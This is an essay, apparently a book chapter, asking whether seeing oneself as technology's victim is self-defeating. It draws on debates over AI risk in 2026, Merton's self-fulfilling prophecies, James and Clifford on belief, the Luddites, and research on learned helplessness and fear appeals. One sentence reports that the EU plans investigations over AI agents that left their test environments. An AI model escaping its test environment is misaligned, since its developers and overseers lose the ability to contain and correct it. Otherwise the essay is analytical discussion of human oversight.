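Keeping an AI system under its operator's control is largely a job for engineers, but in September 2026 the public began to argue about steering AI collectively. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge in public attention to the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

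Sharp wrote his essay during this period and called the previous ten days of conversation absurd and irresponsible. He thought ordinary people were frightened because they were too busy with jobs and families to notice how often AI researchers warn of danger. But Hubinger's two judgements are consistent, because someone can think that today's models are safe and that their successors may not be. METR's reason for calling the risk low leads to much the same position.

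Insiders disagree about what someone with Coxon's fears should do. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies. Amodei believes they can do more by staying. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies soon take more interest in those practices. Both men treat talented staff as a source of pressure on companies. Leaving would deprive a careless company of people it needs, but it would also leave fewer people inside to object.

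The episode resembles Henderson's warning about leaded petrol, except that the public listened straight away. An optimist would expect a free society to react like this, while a pessimist also expects alarm but doubts that it will change what companies build.

### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

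This would surprise anyone who models AI companies as the two firms in the race, since a firm that is careful alone gets the worst result. OpenAI had also said in August that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. So companies can slow down without a law, at least when they lose little by it and the public is watching.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how long the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is only about 5 to 7% of the six-week delay, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since a delay can take away much of one company's lead and still make little difference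 to the field.

Another of Anthropic's measures would, if it lasted, delay progress more than postponing a single training run, because it would apply to every new model. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects to add about two months to the first timeline and three and a half to five months to the second.

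The two men disagree more deeply about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei says people can make the risks very small if they choose well, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". He considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China allows. He would therefore pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

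Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection is fair. Amodei gives a reason to think that choices affect the risk, but the right choice could still be the long slowdown he rejects. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise depends on evidence that would change his mind, and METR doubts that the company's methods would supply it.

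Calvin judges Anthropic by its spending. His evidence includes computing deals worth $500 billion and a revised safety policy that drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei replies that the deals are ordinary business, that the company needed flexibility, and that it has made many costly decisions for safety. The six-week delay is real but weak evidence for the optimist, because a company can wait that long and still compete. A pessimist would have to reconsider if a leading company gave up its position.

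### Laws, investigations and a call for agreement

Governments, unlike companies, can slow every company at once. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law, and critics say it reaches too far, as in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

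Amodei's proposals would let companies continue under supervision. They would have to assess the risks of each new model, submit it to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a training run or a release. Lifland supports most of this, but expects officials' judgements to be disputed because the science of measuring risk is so poor. According to Amodei, the White House has endorsed similar steps in an accord on superintelligence and set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. Washington and Moscow set up a similar hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

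Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month over the agents that left their test environments. Since August, EU law has allowed the Commission to restrict a model's sale and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Some lawyers argue, however, that the law exempts research and so does not cover tests. If they are right, it would apply once a model is on sale but not during testing, when these agents got out.

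The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made the broadest proposal. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks.

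Burnham is setting a requirement when he says "always", as Suleyman is with "forever". He has also indicated that a British law on AI should wait for international principles, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a law in September. Waiting makes sense if the main obstacle is a race between countries, but it delays the law if the principles take years to agree.

Optimists and pessimists can both explain bills, investigations and speeches, but they disagree about whether a government will actually stop a company from doing something profitable. By 5 December 2026, no government had used these new powers to block a leading AI model. If Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents is right, governments have until September 2027 to respond, which is far less time than they took to deal with CFCs and before Britain's G20 presidency ends.

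## Whether seeing oneself as technology's victim is self-defeating

Andreessen does not explain why a victim mentality toward technology should be self-defeating, but an argument is easy to supply. People who think they can't control a technology try less hard to control it, so they lose control they could have kept and become as powerless as they believed they were.

The argument applies to both kinds of mastery. Engineers give up operator control if they assume nobody can correct a faulty machine, because they will not look for the fault. Citizens who assume technology companies always get their way will not vote or organise against them, and so give up collective steering.

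### A bank run and a trade union

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named this kind of process in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* and illustrated it with an imaginary bank. The Last National Bank is sound until a rumour spreads in 1932 that it can't pay its debts. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. Merton also describes a student who is so sure of failing an exam that he worries instead of studying. He adds that predictions don't affect nature in this way, since forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't change its orbit.

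Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. A student who would have failed however hard he studied loses nothing by giving up. Likewise, people can lose control of a technology through despair only if their efforts would have helped. This argument that a victim mentality is self-defeating therefore depends partly on Andreessen's other claim, that people have some mastery of technology to lose.

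Merton was mainly interested in racial discrimination. White trade unionists of his time kept black workers out of their unions because they thought of them as strikebreakers. Many black workers, shut out of the unions and of most good jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, and the unionists saw this as proof. The unionists were the powerful group, and they held the damaging false belief. Black workers who said that the unions were harming them were right, and a more confident attitude would not have got them admitted. Merton reports that where unions did admit black workers, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

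He also doubted that people can simply decide to drop such beliefs, since goodwill "cannot be turned on and off like a faucet". He had more confidence in changing institutions. Bank runs became rare in the United States after the federal government began insuring deposits in 1934, because depositors no longer had a reason to rush to withdraw their money. Likewise, if people feel powerless over technology, giving them some power over it may do more good than urging them to be optimistic.

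### The climber and the shipowner

The American philosopher William James thought that confidence could sometimes save a life. In "The Sentiment of Rationality" he imagines getting stuck while climbing in the Alps, where the only way out is a terrible leap that he has no experience of making and no evidence he can make. If he trusts himself, he will jump well and land safely, but if he doubts himself, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. In *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, Lee uses the passage as a model case of a belief that helps to make itself true.

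James's climber falls partly because he has just read an essay that forbids belief without evidence. That essay, *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) by the English mathematician William Clifford, describes a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about the ship, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages and storms, and he decides to trust in Providence and stop suspecting its builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance money.

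Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence did not entitle him to believe the ship was safe. In Clifford's view, the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. The owner infers from past voyages that the next one will be safe, much as Andreessen infers that humans "will always be" masters of technology because they "have been" so far. The comparison is unfair to Andreessen in one respect, since the owner stayed ashore while his passengers took the risk, whereas nobody would escape the danger if humanity lost control of AI.

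Clifford understood that such beliefs are attractive because people enjoy the sense of power that comes with thinking they know how to deal with something. He thought this was the best of pleasures when they had earned it by investigation, because they could then be glad that humanity has "got mastery over more of the world", but that without investigation they had only the feeling of power.

Clifford argues that someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. This would apply even to a shipowner who believed in his ship but had her inspected anyway. That is a good reason for AI companies to let outsiders test their systems, however sincere the companies' confidence.

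Clifford would still have allowed the climber to jump, though, because he accepted that people often have to act on probabilities before they have enough evidence for a belief. The climber can jump because it is his best chance, without believing that he will land. James would answer that a half-hearted jumper jumps badly. But even if full commitment raises the climber's chance of landing from 50% to 70%, he can commit for that reason and still recognize that he might fall.

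James also gives the climber no other way down. If there were a path that took two hours, the same confidence might kill him. The shipowner can still inspect his ship, repair it or keep it in port. A company deciding whether to release an AI system is usually in the shipowner's position, though its managers may feel more like the climber if a rival is close behind.

James himself set a limit on the power of confidence. He wrote that wishes should play no part in beliefs about the movements of the stars or about history, because those facts do not depend on what the believer does. The same is true of some facts about AI. Once engineers finish training a system, their faith in it will not change whether it has goals they did not intend. Their attitude can affect only what they do next, such as whether they look for those goals.

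### Deutsch's duty to be optimistic

The Deutsch quotation near the end of Andreessen's manifesto begins "We have a duty to be optimistic". The idea comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Deutsch credited Popper in the original tweet, but Quote Differ's *Eric Schmidt misquotes David Deutsch omits Popper attribution* shows that others who quoted him dropped the credit. The manifesto also omits it.

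In *The Bright Side*, an extract from *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". He argues that failure is always due to a lack of knowledge. Deutsch (2007), in *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible*, adds that how people explain failure is "a major determinant of success". Someone who blames ignorance rather than fate has a reason to learn and try again. This is the most attractive version of the case against a victim mentality, because it encourages people to keep looking for solutions without requiring them to expect success.

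Deutsch illustrates it with an old story. A man condemned to death by a king wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he made the bargain, he answers that a lot can happen in a year. The king might die, the man himself might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch admires the man because his plan allows for ideas he hasn't had yet.

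But the prisoner, like James's climber, is already trapped and loses nothing by the bargain. A free man would be foolish to stake his life on teaching a horse to talk. People who have not yet built superintelligence are in the free man's position, so the story supports working hard on how to control it, but not building it before that problem is solved. Deutsch also uses the term *blind optimism* for proceeding as if bad outcomes will not happen.

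Bizcommunity's *The principle of optimism* opens by quoting Popper as saying that people have a duty "not to prophecy evil" but to fight for a better world. Popper's lifelong objection was to unconditional predictions of where history is going, such as "We will always be the masters of technology." It doesn't apply to conditional warnings about AI, such as "This will end badly unless we change it," though the quotation may sound like a rebuke to anyone who gives them.

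### What matters is whether effort helps

Suppose a power company is handing its grid to an AI system. Keeping operator control, so that its staff can correct the system and switch it off, is worth 100 to the company. Without special effort, it has a 40% chance of keeping control. Testing the off switch regularly and training staff to run the grid by hand costs 10 and raises the chance to 80%. The company gets 40 on average without the effort and 70 (80 minus 10) with it, a net gain of 30.

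Whether managers make the effort depends on what they believe about the two chances.

| What the managers believe | Chance of control without effort | Chance of control with effort | Expected net gain from effort | Do they make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure is certain | 0% | 0% | -10 | No |
| Failure is likely | 5% | 25% | +10 | Yes |
| The true figures | 40% | 80% | +30 | Yes |
| Success is likely | 90% | 95% | -5 | No |
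| Success is certain | 100% | 100% | -10 | No |

Managers who are sure of failure skip the effort, which saves them 10 but halves their real chance of keeping control. This is the self-defeating attitude Andreessen has in mind, but managers who are sure of success do the same thing, with the same result. Since the effort costs 10 and control is worth 100, managers will make the effort only if they believe it raises their chance of control by more than ten percentage points. Those who expect to fail three times out of four even with the effort still make it, while those who are 90% confident of success do not.

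Managers who are sure of failure and managers who are sure of success both lose control 60% of the time. When that happens, the first group can say they were right, but the second group's belief has helped to make itself false. The belief that "we will always be the masters of technology" can defeat itself in this way if it persuades people to stop doing what keeps them in charge.

Andreessen could reply that he wants people to be active, and his manifesto ends with "It's time to build." But building a more powerful system is different from keeping it under control. If the managers spend their 10 on a faster AI system, they may be very active and still have only a 40% chance of being able to switch it off.

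The power company can make the effort alone, but collective steering usually takes many people. Suppose a million people would each have to spend 10 on campaigning for a law on AI. Keeping collective steering is worth 100 to each of them, and if they all campaigned, the chance of keeping it would rise from 40% to 80%. Each would gain 30, as the company did. But if each person's campaigning contributes equally, it raises the chance by only 0.00004 percentage points, which is worth 0.00004 to that person and costs them 10.

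A campaigner who says "nothing I do will make any difference" is therefore very nearly right, and may stay at home without having a victim mentality. Telling them that humans are the masters of technology will not help, because only the million people together have that mastery. Someone who cares about the others as much as about themselves has a better reason to act, since one person's effort is worth 40 to the million people together. Organisations can also change what each person stands to gain or lose by acting. In a strike ballot, for example, workers agree to walk out only if enough of their colleagues will do the same, so nobody has to strike alone.

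### Warnings that people heed

People who warn about existential risk mostly want somebody to act. In the table's terms, they think failure is likely but effort is worthwhile.

People who warn about losing control of technology may look foolish if their warnings succeed. Nielsen points out that a very strong argument that AI could cause a catastrophe would probably change what people do, and so avert the catastrophe. Merton had called such cases "suicidal prophecies" in a footnote, in contrast to self-fulfilling ones. If an engineer warns the power company that it will probably lose control, and the company then makes the effort, it will keep control four times out of five, and each time somebody will be able to say that the engineer was wrong.

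In the late 1990s programmers warned that computers storing the year as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about how much of that work was necessary. They would have the same doubt about any successful effort to keep AI under control. A warning that doesn't come true may still have been useful, but not all such warnings are. To judge whether one was, we have to ask what people changed and what would probably have happened otherwise.

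Warnings can also make people give up. Nielsen admits that he had to struggle against what he calls a "despondency trap". In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Davis (2026) writes that the reactions he saw to Dario Amodei's September essay on AI ranged from "total resignation" to the hope that governments would now regulate. These mixed reactions show that a warning need not produce fatalism, and psychologists have run experiments on when fear leads to action.

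Nielsen thinks good futures tend to come from wise optimists and bad futures from foolish ones. He compares the foolish optimist to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism", denies the illness and carries on as before. A wise optimist accepts the diagnosis and looks for the best treatment. Like Andreessen, Nielsen insists that people decide how AI develops, writing that AI timelines are "something we are collectively deciding". He therefore concludes that people should put far more work into safety.

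Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, makes a milder version of Andreessen's charge in *In defense of AI optimism*. He argues that people will get the benefits of AI in medicine and education only if lawmakers, institutions and founders are willing to experiment, and that pessimism makes voters and investors less willing to back them. He considers scepticism necessary because it leads to further questions, and he wants institutions that share out the risks and rewards fairly. But he thinks the easiest way to start is to challenge "prophets of doom".

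One of his examples supports the prophets. He praises the people who fought for seat belts against public doubt. In the United States, they included Ralph Nader, whose book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) told drivers that carmakers were harming them by knowingly selling dangerous cars. His warning led to safer cars. Congress passed a vehicle safety law the next year, and regulators required seat belts in new cars from 1968.

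### Luddites and plaintiffs

In the manifesto, Andreessen writes that technology and markets have raised living standards for hundreds of years "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. According to Portside's *Rethinking the Luddites in the Age of A.I.*, a London newspaper reported in December 1811 that 20,000 workers around Nottingham had lost their jobs to new machinery and that protesters had broken 900 lace frames.

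Many Luddites were highly skilled and used machines every day, and they did not object to technology as such. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* describes them as afraid of what the new machines would do to people and of "who controlled the terms of technological change". They wanted a say in collective decisions about how technology was steered.

The Luddites certainly saw themselves as victims, but they were not passive. Snow (2026), in *We Can Do Better than Luddism*, recalls that they sent threatening letters as well as breaking machines. Other knitters asked Parliament to regulate the trade, and the House of Commons passed a bill, but the House of Lords rejected it. Parliament also made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent in soldiers. The Luddites failed because the state was stronger than they were. Snow thinks today's workers would learn more from nineteenth-century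 shipwrights, who organised.

In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy*, Bateman and Merchant (2026) apply the history to AI. Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, sees the disruption as part of an old struggle in which employers use new technology as leverage over their staff. If he is right, workers who blame AI itself are mistaken about what is harming them, and their best response is to bargain with their employers.

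Others go to court. In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books. A judge ruled in June 2025 that training AI on books could be lawful, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The writers gained more money than control, since they did not stop anyone from training AI on books. But they got the money by claiming that a technology company had harmed them. The law requires plaintiffs to show that they have suffered harm, so people who refused on principle to see themselves as victims could not sue.

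Some critics prefer political action. Nichols (2026), in *As AI Breathes Down Our Necks, It's Time for a Luddite Renaissance*, praises Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres. A moratorium might be a bad policy, and people who campaign against a useful technology may well harm themselves if they succeed. Their mistake would then be choosing the wrong goal rather than giving up.

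Andreessen complains that critics of nuclear power were too effective, so his charge that a victim mentality is self-defeating better fits someone who sees each new technology as another harm done to them and never complains to anyone who could do something about it.

### "AI cannot be stopped"

People who are excited about technology can also be fatalistic about it. In a 2011 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the futurist Jamais Cascio argued that stories in which technology destroys humanity and stories in which it lifts humanity to a higher state are the same story. In both, people are "hapless victims of techno-destiny" with no say in what happens and no responsibility for it. He thought this was dangerous because people who give up leave the decisions to those who would use powerful tools to manipulate them. He preferred a third story, "Prevail", in which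 people choose how technology changes their lives.

By Cascio's standard, parts of the manifesto encourage a victim mentality. Andreessen promises readers a wonderful future through an endless upward spiral, but gives them no more say in it than a story about doom would. A weakness of Cascio's own argument is that he shows the belief that technology is beyond control is dangerous, but not that it is false.

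Kochan and Dyer, in *Giving Wisdom to the Machines*, similarly object that people who predict a loss of control assume a passive society, although no absolute law determines "the shape and consequences of innovation". This objection applies to anyone who says that humans will lose control whatever they do, but not to researchers who describe what will happen if nobody acts and then propose legislation.

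The charge of self-defeat is much stronger against the claim that nobody can stop AI. An essay published by RIT lists "innovation can't be stopped" among the basic truths that people accuse Luddites of ignoring. Untangled's *The Inevitability Machine* argues that once people accept that AI is inevitable, they stop imagining other futures. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz goes further in The Maybe's *Beware the AI Prophets*, describing an executive's forecast as a command in disguise. If managers believe that AI will soon do their employees' jobs, they buy the product and reorganise the company around it, which makes the forecast come true.

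Véliz's account fits products that people can decline to buy. But forecasts alone can't make a product work, and a company that reorganises around software that fails will soon have to hire people again.

Rivalry between AI developers is closer to another of Merton's examples, in which two nations believe that war is inevitable. Each arms itself in defence, each sees the other's weapons as a threat, and they end up fighting. The payoffs determine whether the belief that nobody can stop AI fulfils itself in this way. In the original two-firm race, each firm does better by moving fast whatever its rival does, so its beliefs about the rival do not affect its choice.

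Beliefs do matter if a rushed product might ruin the firm that releases it. In that version, being careful is worth 3 to a firm if its rival is careful and 0 if its rival is fast. Going fast is worth 2 if the rival is careful and 1 if the rival is fast. If a firm thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, care is worth 3*p* on average and speed is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so care is better when *p* is above one half. Two firms will therefore both be careful and get 3 each if they both put *p* slightly above one half, but will both rush and get 1 each if they put it slightly below. Each firm that rushed will then think its distrust was justified.

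A chief executive who announces that nobody can stop AI lowers everyone's estimate of *p*, and in this version of the race that alone can start it. The remedy is to give the firms good reason to trust one another, such as inspections. Hoping that a rival will be careful would be as reckless as the shipowner's faith in his ship.

### Resentment and attitude

In his manifesto, Andreessen also calls for "an absolute rejection of resentment" and describes critics of technology as suffering from *ressentiment*, which he defines as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage that gives them mistaken values. He offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain".

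The term comes from Friedrich Nietzsche, another of the manifesto's patron saints. In *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he used it for the hatred felt by people who are too weak to act against those who dominate them, and who take imaginary revenge by calling strength evil. The Luddites and the writers who sued Anthropic do not fit this description, because they did act.

Even if every critic were resentful, they could still be right. We can reasonably trust resentful critics less, as we can trust an investor less when he praises what he has invested in, but in both cases we should still check the claims. Andreessen promises to explain to critics that "their fears are unwarranted". Calling them resentful can't replace that explanation as an answer to their criticism.

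Andreessen's diagnosis of a victim mentality also applies to him. His manifesto opens with "We are being lied to" and later describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has lasted six decades. People talk this way when they believe powerful forces have wronged them. Andreessen would no doubt reply, correctly, that he describes the harm in order to fight it, but his critics can say the same about the harms they describe.

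The blogger Andy Masley (2026), an optimist, examines his own motives more closely in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn't feel like choosing options*. He likes markets, thinks technology has made life unbelievably better and is cheerful by temperament. He notices that he is drawn to the view that AI will make the world strange but not endanger it, partly because of the kind of person holding that view would make him. When he walks past his local bookshop in Washington, the risk seems unreal to him, as if ordinary life were protecting him from it.

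Masley does not consider this an adult way to think about the next ten years. He writes that the same impulse would have led him to play down both world wars before they began and the risk of nuclear war after them, and that the world "doesn't react to the vibes we want to give off". This is consistent with James's point that the climber's confidence helps only because it changes how he jumps. A cheerful mood affects an AI system only if it changes what somebody does about the system. People can also adopt gloomy beliefs for the sake of an image, and those have no more effect on the world.

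Masley was a teacher when Covid-19 reached the United States. About a week and a half before his school closed, while most of his colleagues were still laughing at the idea that it would, he began telling his pupils to take their belongings home every day. He had also spent a lot of time persuading pupils that climate change would not destroy society within a few years. When someone anonymously threatened to shoot people at the school, he went to work as usual because he knew that such threats are nearly always false and thought the drive there was more dangerous.

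## What research shows about helplessness, fear and action

Psychologists can test two parts of the argument that a victim mentality is self-defeating: that people who feel powerless try less than others in the same position, and that alarming messages make people feel powerless or give up. The evidence is fairly good for the first and much weaker for the second.

### Learned helplessness

The best-known experiments began with an accident at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. *From helplessness to controllability* recounts how two graduate students gave dogs 64 electric shocks, each paired with a tone. Most of the dogs later failed to escape shocks in a different box, where they only had to jump a low barrier. Two fellow students, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier, investigated why.

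A 1967 experiment compared three groups of eight dogs. The first group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The second received the same shocks but could not stop them, and the third received none. The dogs were later put in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight dogs in the second group failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, compared with one in the third group and none in the first. Since the first two groups had received the same shocks, the difference between them came from the lack of control.

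Donald Hiroto found a similar effect in students in 1974, using loud noise instead of shocks. Students who had been unable to stop the noise often put up with a later noise that they could have stopped. Hiroto also told some students that the later task depended on skill and others that it depended on chance, and those told "chance" were less successful at escaping the noise. This result supports Andreessen better than the dog experiments do, because it suggests that telling people they have no control can be enough to reduce their effort.

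For decades Seligman and Maier believed the dogs had learned that they were helpless. In 2016 they reversed this explanation, largely because of Maier's research on rats' brains. They now think that passivity is an animal's default response to prolonged distress, and that the animal learns instead that it has control. *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing* summarises their view that detecting control turns on brain circuits that suppress helplessness. When Maier's laboratory used a drug to switch off part of this circuitry, rats that had been able to stop the shocks later became as passive as rats that had not.

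If the new explanation is right, people can be passive without reading gloomy books, and reading cheerful ones may not change that. They need to find out that their actions work. In 1968 Seligman, Maier and James Geer treated helpless dogs by repeatedly dragging them over the barrier until they began to jump on their own. For someone who feels powerless over technology, the equivalent might be getting a bank to overturn a decision its software made.

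The dogs were also right that they couldn't stop the first set of shocks. Their mistake was to stay passive later, when they could escape. Someone who gives up after an AI company ignores ten letters makes the same mistake only if an eleventh letter, or some other action, would work.

### Confidence in oneself and in a group

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that they can carry out the action a situation calls for. In 1977 he and two colleagues worked with 33 people who had a severe fear of snakes. Some handled a snake with a therapist's help, some only watched the therapist handle it, and some received no treatment. Those who handled the snake gained the most confidence and could afterwards do the most tasks involving a snake. People's confidence predicted quite accurately which tasks they could manage.

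In 1998 Alexander Stajkovic and Fred Luthans combined 114 studies of self-efficacy and performance at work and found an average correlation of 0.38, which means that differences in confidence were associated with about 14% of the variation in performance. But performing well also makes people more confident. In 2013 Traci Sitzmann and Gillian Yeo combined studies that followed the same people over time. Confidence had a correlation of 0.23 with later performance, which fell to 0.06 once they allowed for people's general improvement during a study. Past performance predicted confidence better than confidence predicted later performance.

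Confidence can also do harm. In a 2002 study, Jeffrey Vancouver and colleagues had students play Mastermind, a code-breaking game. When a player's confidence rose, they tended to do worse in the next game, apparently through carelessness. The power company's managers would make a similar mistake if they were too sure of success to test their off switch.

When people try to steer technology together, confidence in their group matters more than confidence in themselves. Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues (2008) combined 182 results from research on protest and other collective action. People were more likely to act, or to intend to, if they believed that their group could succeed (a correlation of about 0.34) or felt that it had suffered an injustice (about 0.35). The first finding supports Andreessen's view that a sense of power encourages action. But seeing oneself as wronged also tends to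 go with action rather than passivity, at least when people believe that others share the grievance.

### People who habitually feel like victims

Gabay, Hameiri and colleagues (2020), in *The Tendency for Interpersonal Victimhood*, come closest to measuring the lasting habit that Andreessen complains about. In eight studies, they developed and tested a questionnaire that measures the tendency to feel like a victim across many kinds of relationship. The trait has four parts: a need for others to recognise one's suffering, a belief in one's moral superiority, a lack of empathy, and a tendency to dwell on past offences.

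People with high scores were more inclined to take revenge on someone who had treated them badly. This supports Andreessen's view that a victim mentality is harmful, but not his view that it is self-defeating because it makes people passive, since revenge takes effort, even if it may be a bad use of it.

Gabay and colleagues studied how people deal with one another. They did not measure attitudes to technology, or whether people who score high on their victimhood scale give up on political campaigns. A high score also can't show whether someone has suffered more wrongs than other people. A delivery driver who correctly thinks an app is cheating drivers out of their pay might still have a low score.

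### What frightening messages do

Health researchers have spent decades testing frightening messages, such as warnings about smoking. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which means a typical person who saw the frightening message ended up closer to what it recommended than about 61% of the comparison group.

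Frightening messages worked better if they also told people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work. For example, Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella tested antismoking messages in 2009 on two samples of nearly 280 smokers each. Frightening messages had almost no effect on smokers' intentions when they included little about how to quit (-0.01), but a large effect when they included more (0.81).

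Frightening messages that offered no remedy had a weak positive effect on average, although some theories predict that they will backfire and a few small experiments found that they did. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general conditions under which fear made things worse, which is strong evidence against the idea that alarm usually produces helplessness.

The evidence that alarm leads to useful action is weaker than the evidence that it changes attitudes and intentions. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved both attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured what people did, and found that adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

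Fear is also better at getting people to do something once than at getting them to keep doing it. That is a problem for anyone who hopes fear will keep AI under control, because people have to keep making von Neumann's "small, correct decisions" indefinitely.

### Useful pessimism and imaginary control

Some people do better when they expect to do badly. In 1986 Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor studied *defensive pessimists*, people who usually succeed but prepare for a task by expecting the worst and thinking through what might go wrong. When the researchers told some defensively pessimistic students that they would probably do well, those students did worse on a set of puzzles than the ones who received no encouragement.

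Stacie Spencer and Norem tried something similar with darts in 1996. Defensive pessimists threw better after imagining mistakes and how to recover from them than after a relaxation exercise, whereas optimists did better after relaxing. These experiments are evidence against telling every worrier to cheer up, particularly one whose job is to find faults in a machine. But they involved students doing short tasks alone, and they don't show that everyone should become a pessimist.

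People can also overestimate their power. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer described a lottery in which office workers bought tickets for a dollar. Half chose their own ticket, and the seller handed the others theirs. When someone later asked what they would sell the ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called this the *illusion of control*. Choosing between chatbots may give customers a similar feeling of control over AI.

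However, Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore found in 2011 that people overestimated their control when they had little but underestimated it when they had a lot. Andreessen may therefore be right that some people have more power over technology than they think. But the finding also suggests that people with the least power overrate it the most, so a person's sense of mastery is poor evidence of how much control they have.

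### Gloomy messages in 63 countries

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than snakes or smoking, because nobody can solve it alone. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, randomly assigning each person to one of the exercises or to a comparison group that read a passage of literature.

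One exercise presented "doom and gloom" about the consequences of climate change. It made people 12.1% more willing to share climate information on social media, the largest increase from any exercise. The researchers also gave everyone a tedious task, searching for certain combinations of digits, and paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight. People who had read the gloomy messages completed fewer pages.

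Andreessen could take this as evidence that gloom leads people to talk more about a problem and do less about it. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have come to see planting a few trees as futile. But two much less gloomy exercises also reduced tree planting. One invited people to work together, and the other asked them to write a letter for a child to read in the future.

The exercises that reduced tree planting also took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. When the researchers adjusted for this, some of the negative effects remained, and five other exercises appeared to increase planting, though none had done so without the adjustment. The experiment gives good reason not to treat sharing as evidence of effort, but it does not show that optimism would have led people to plant more trees.

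The effects also depended on the audience. Writing the letter increased support for climate policies by 2.6%, but the gloomy messages reduced support among people who already doubted climate change. If the same is true of AI, stories about extinction might energise people who are already worried and put off those campaigners most need to persuade.

### Fear and felt control over AI

Critics often complain that warnings about extinction from AI distract people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing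 concern about present problems such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about these present problems than about catastrophe.

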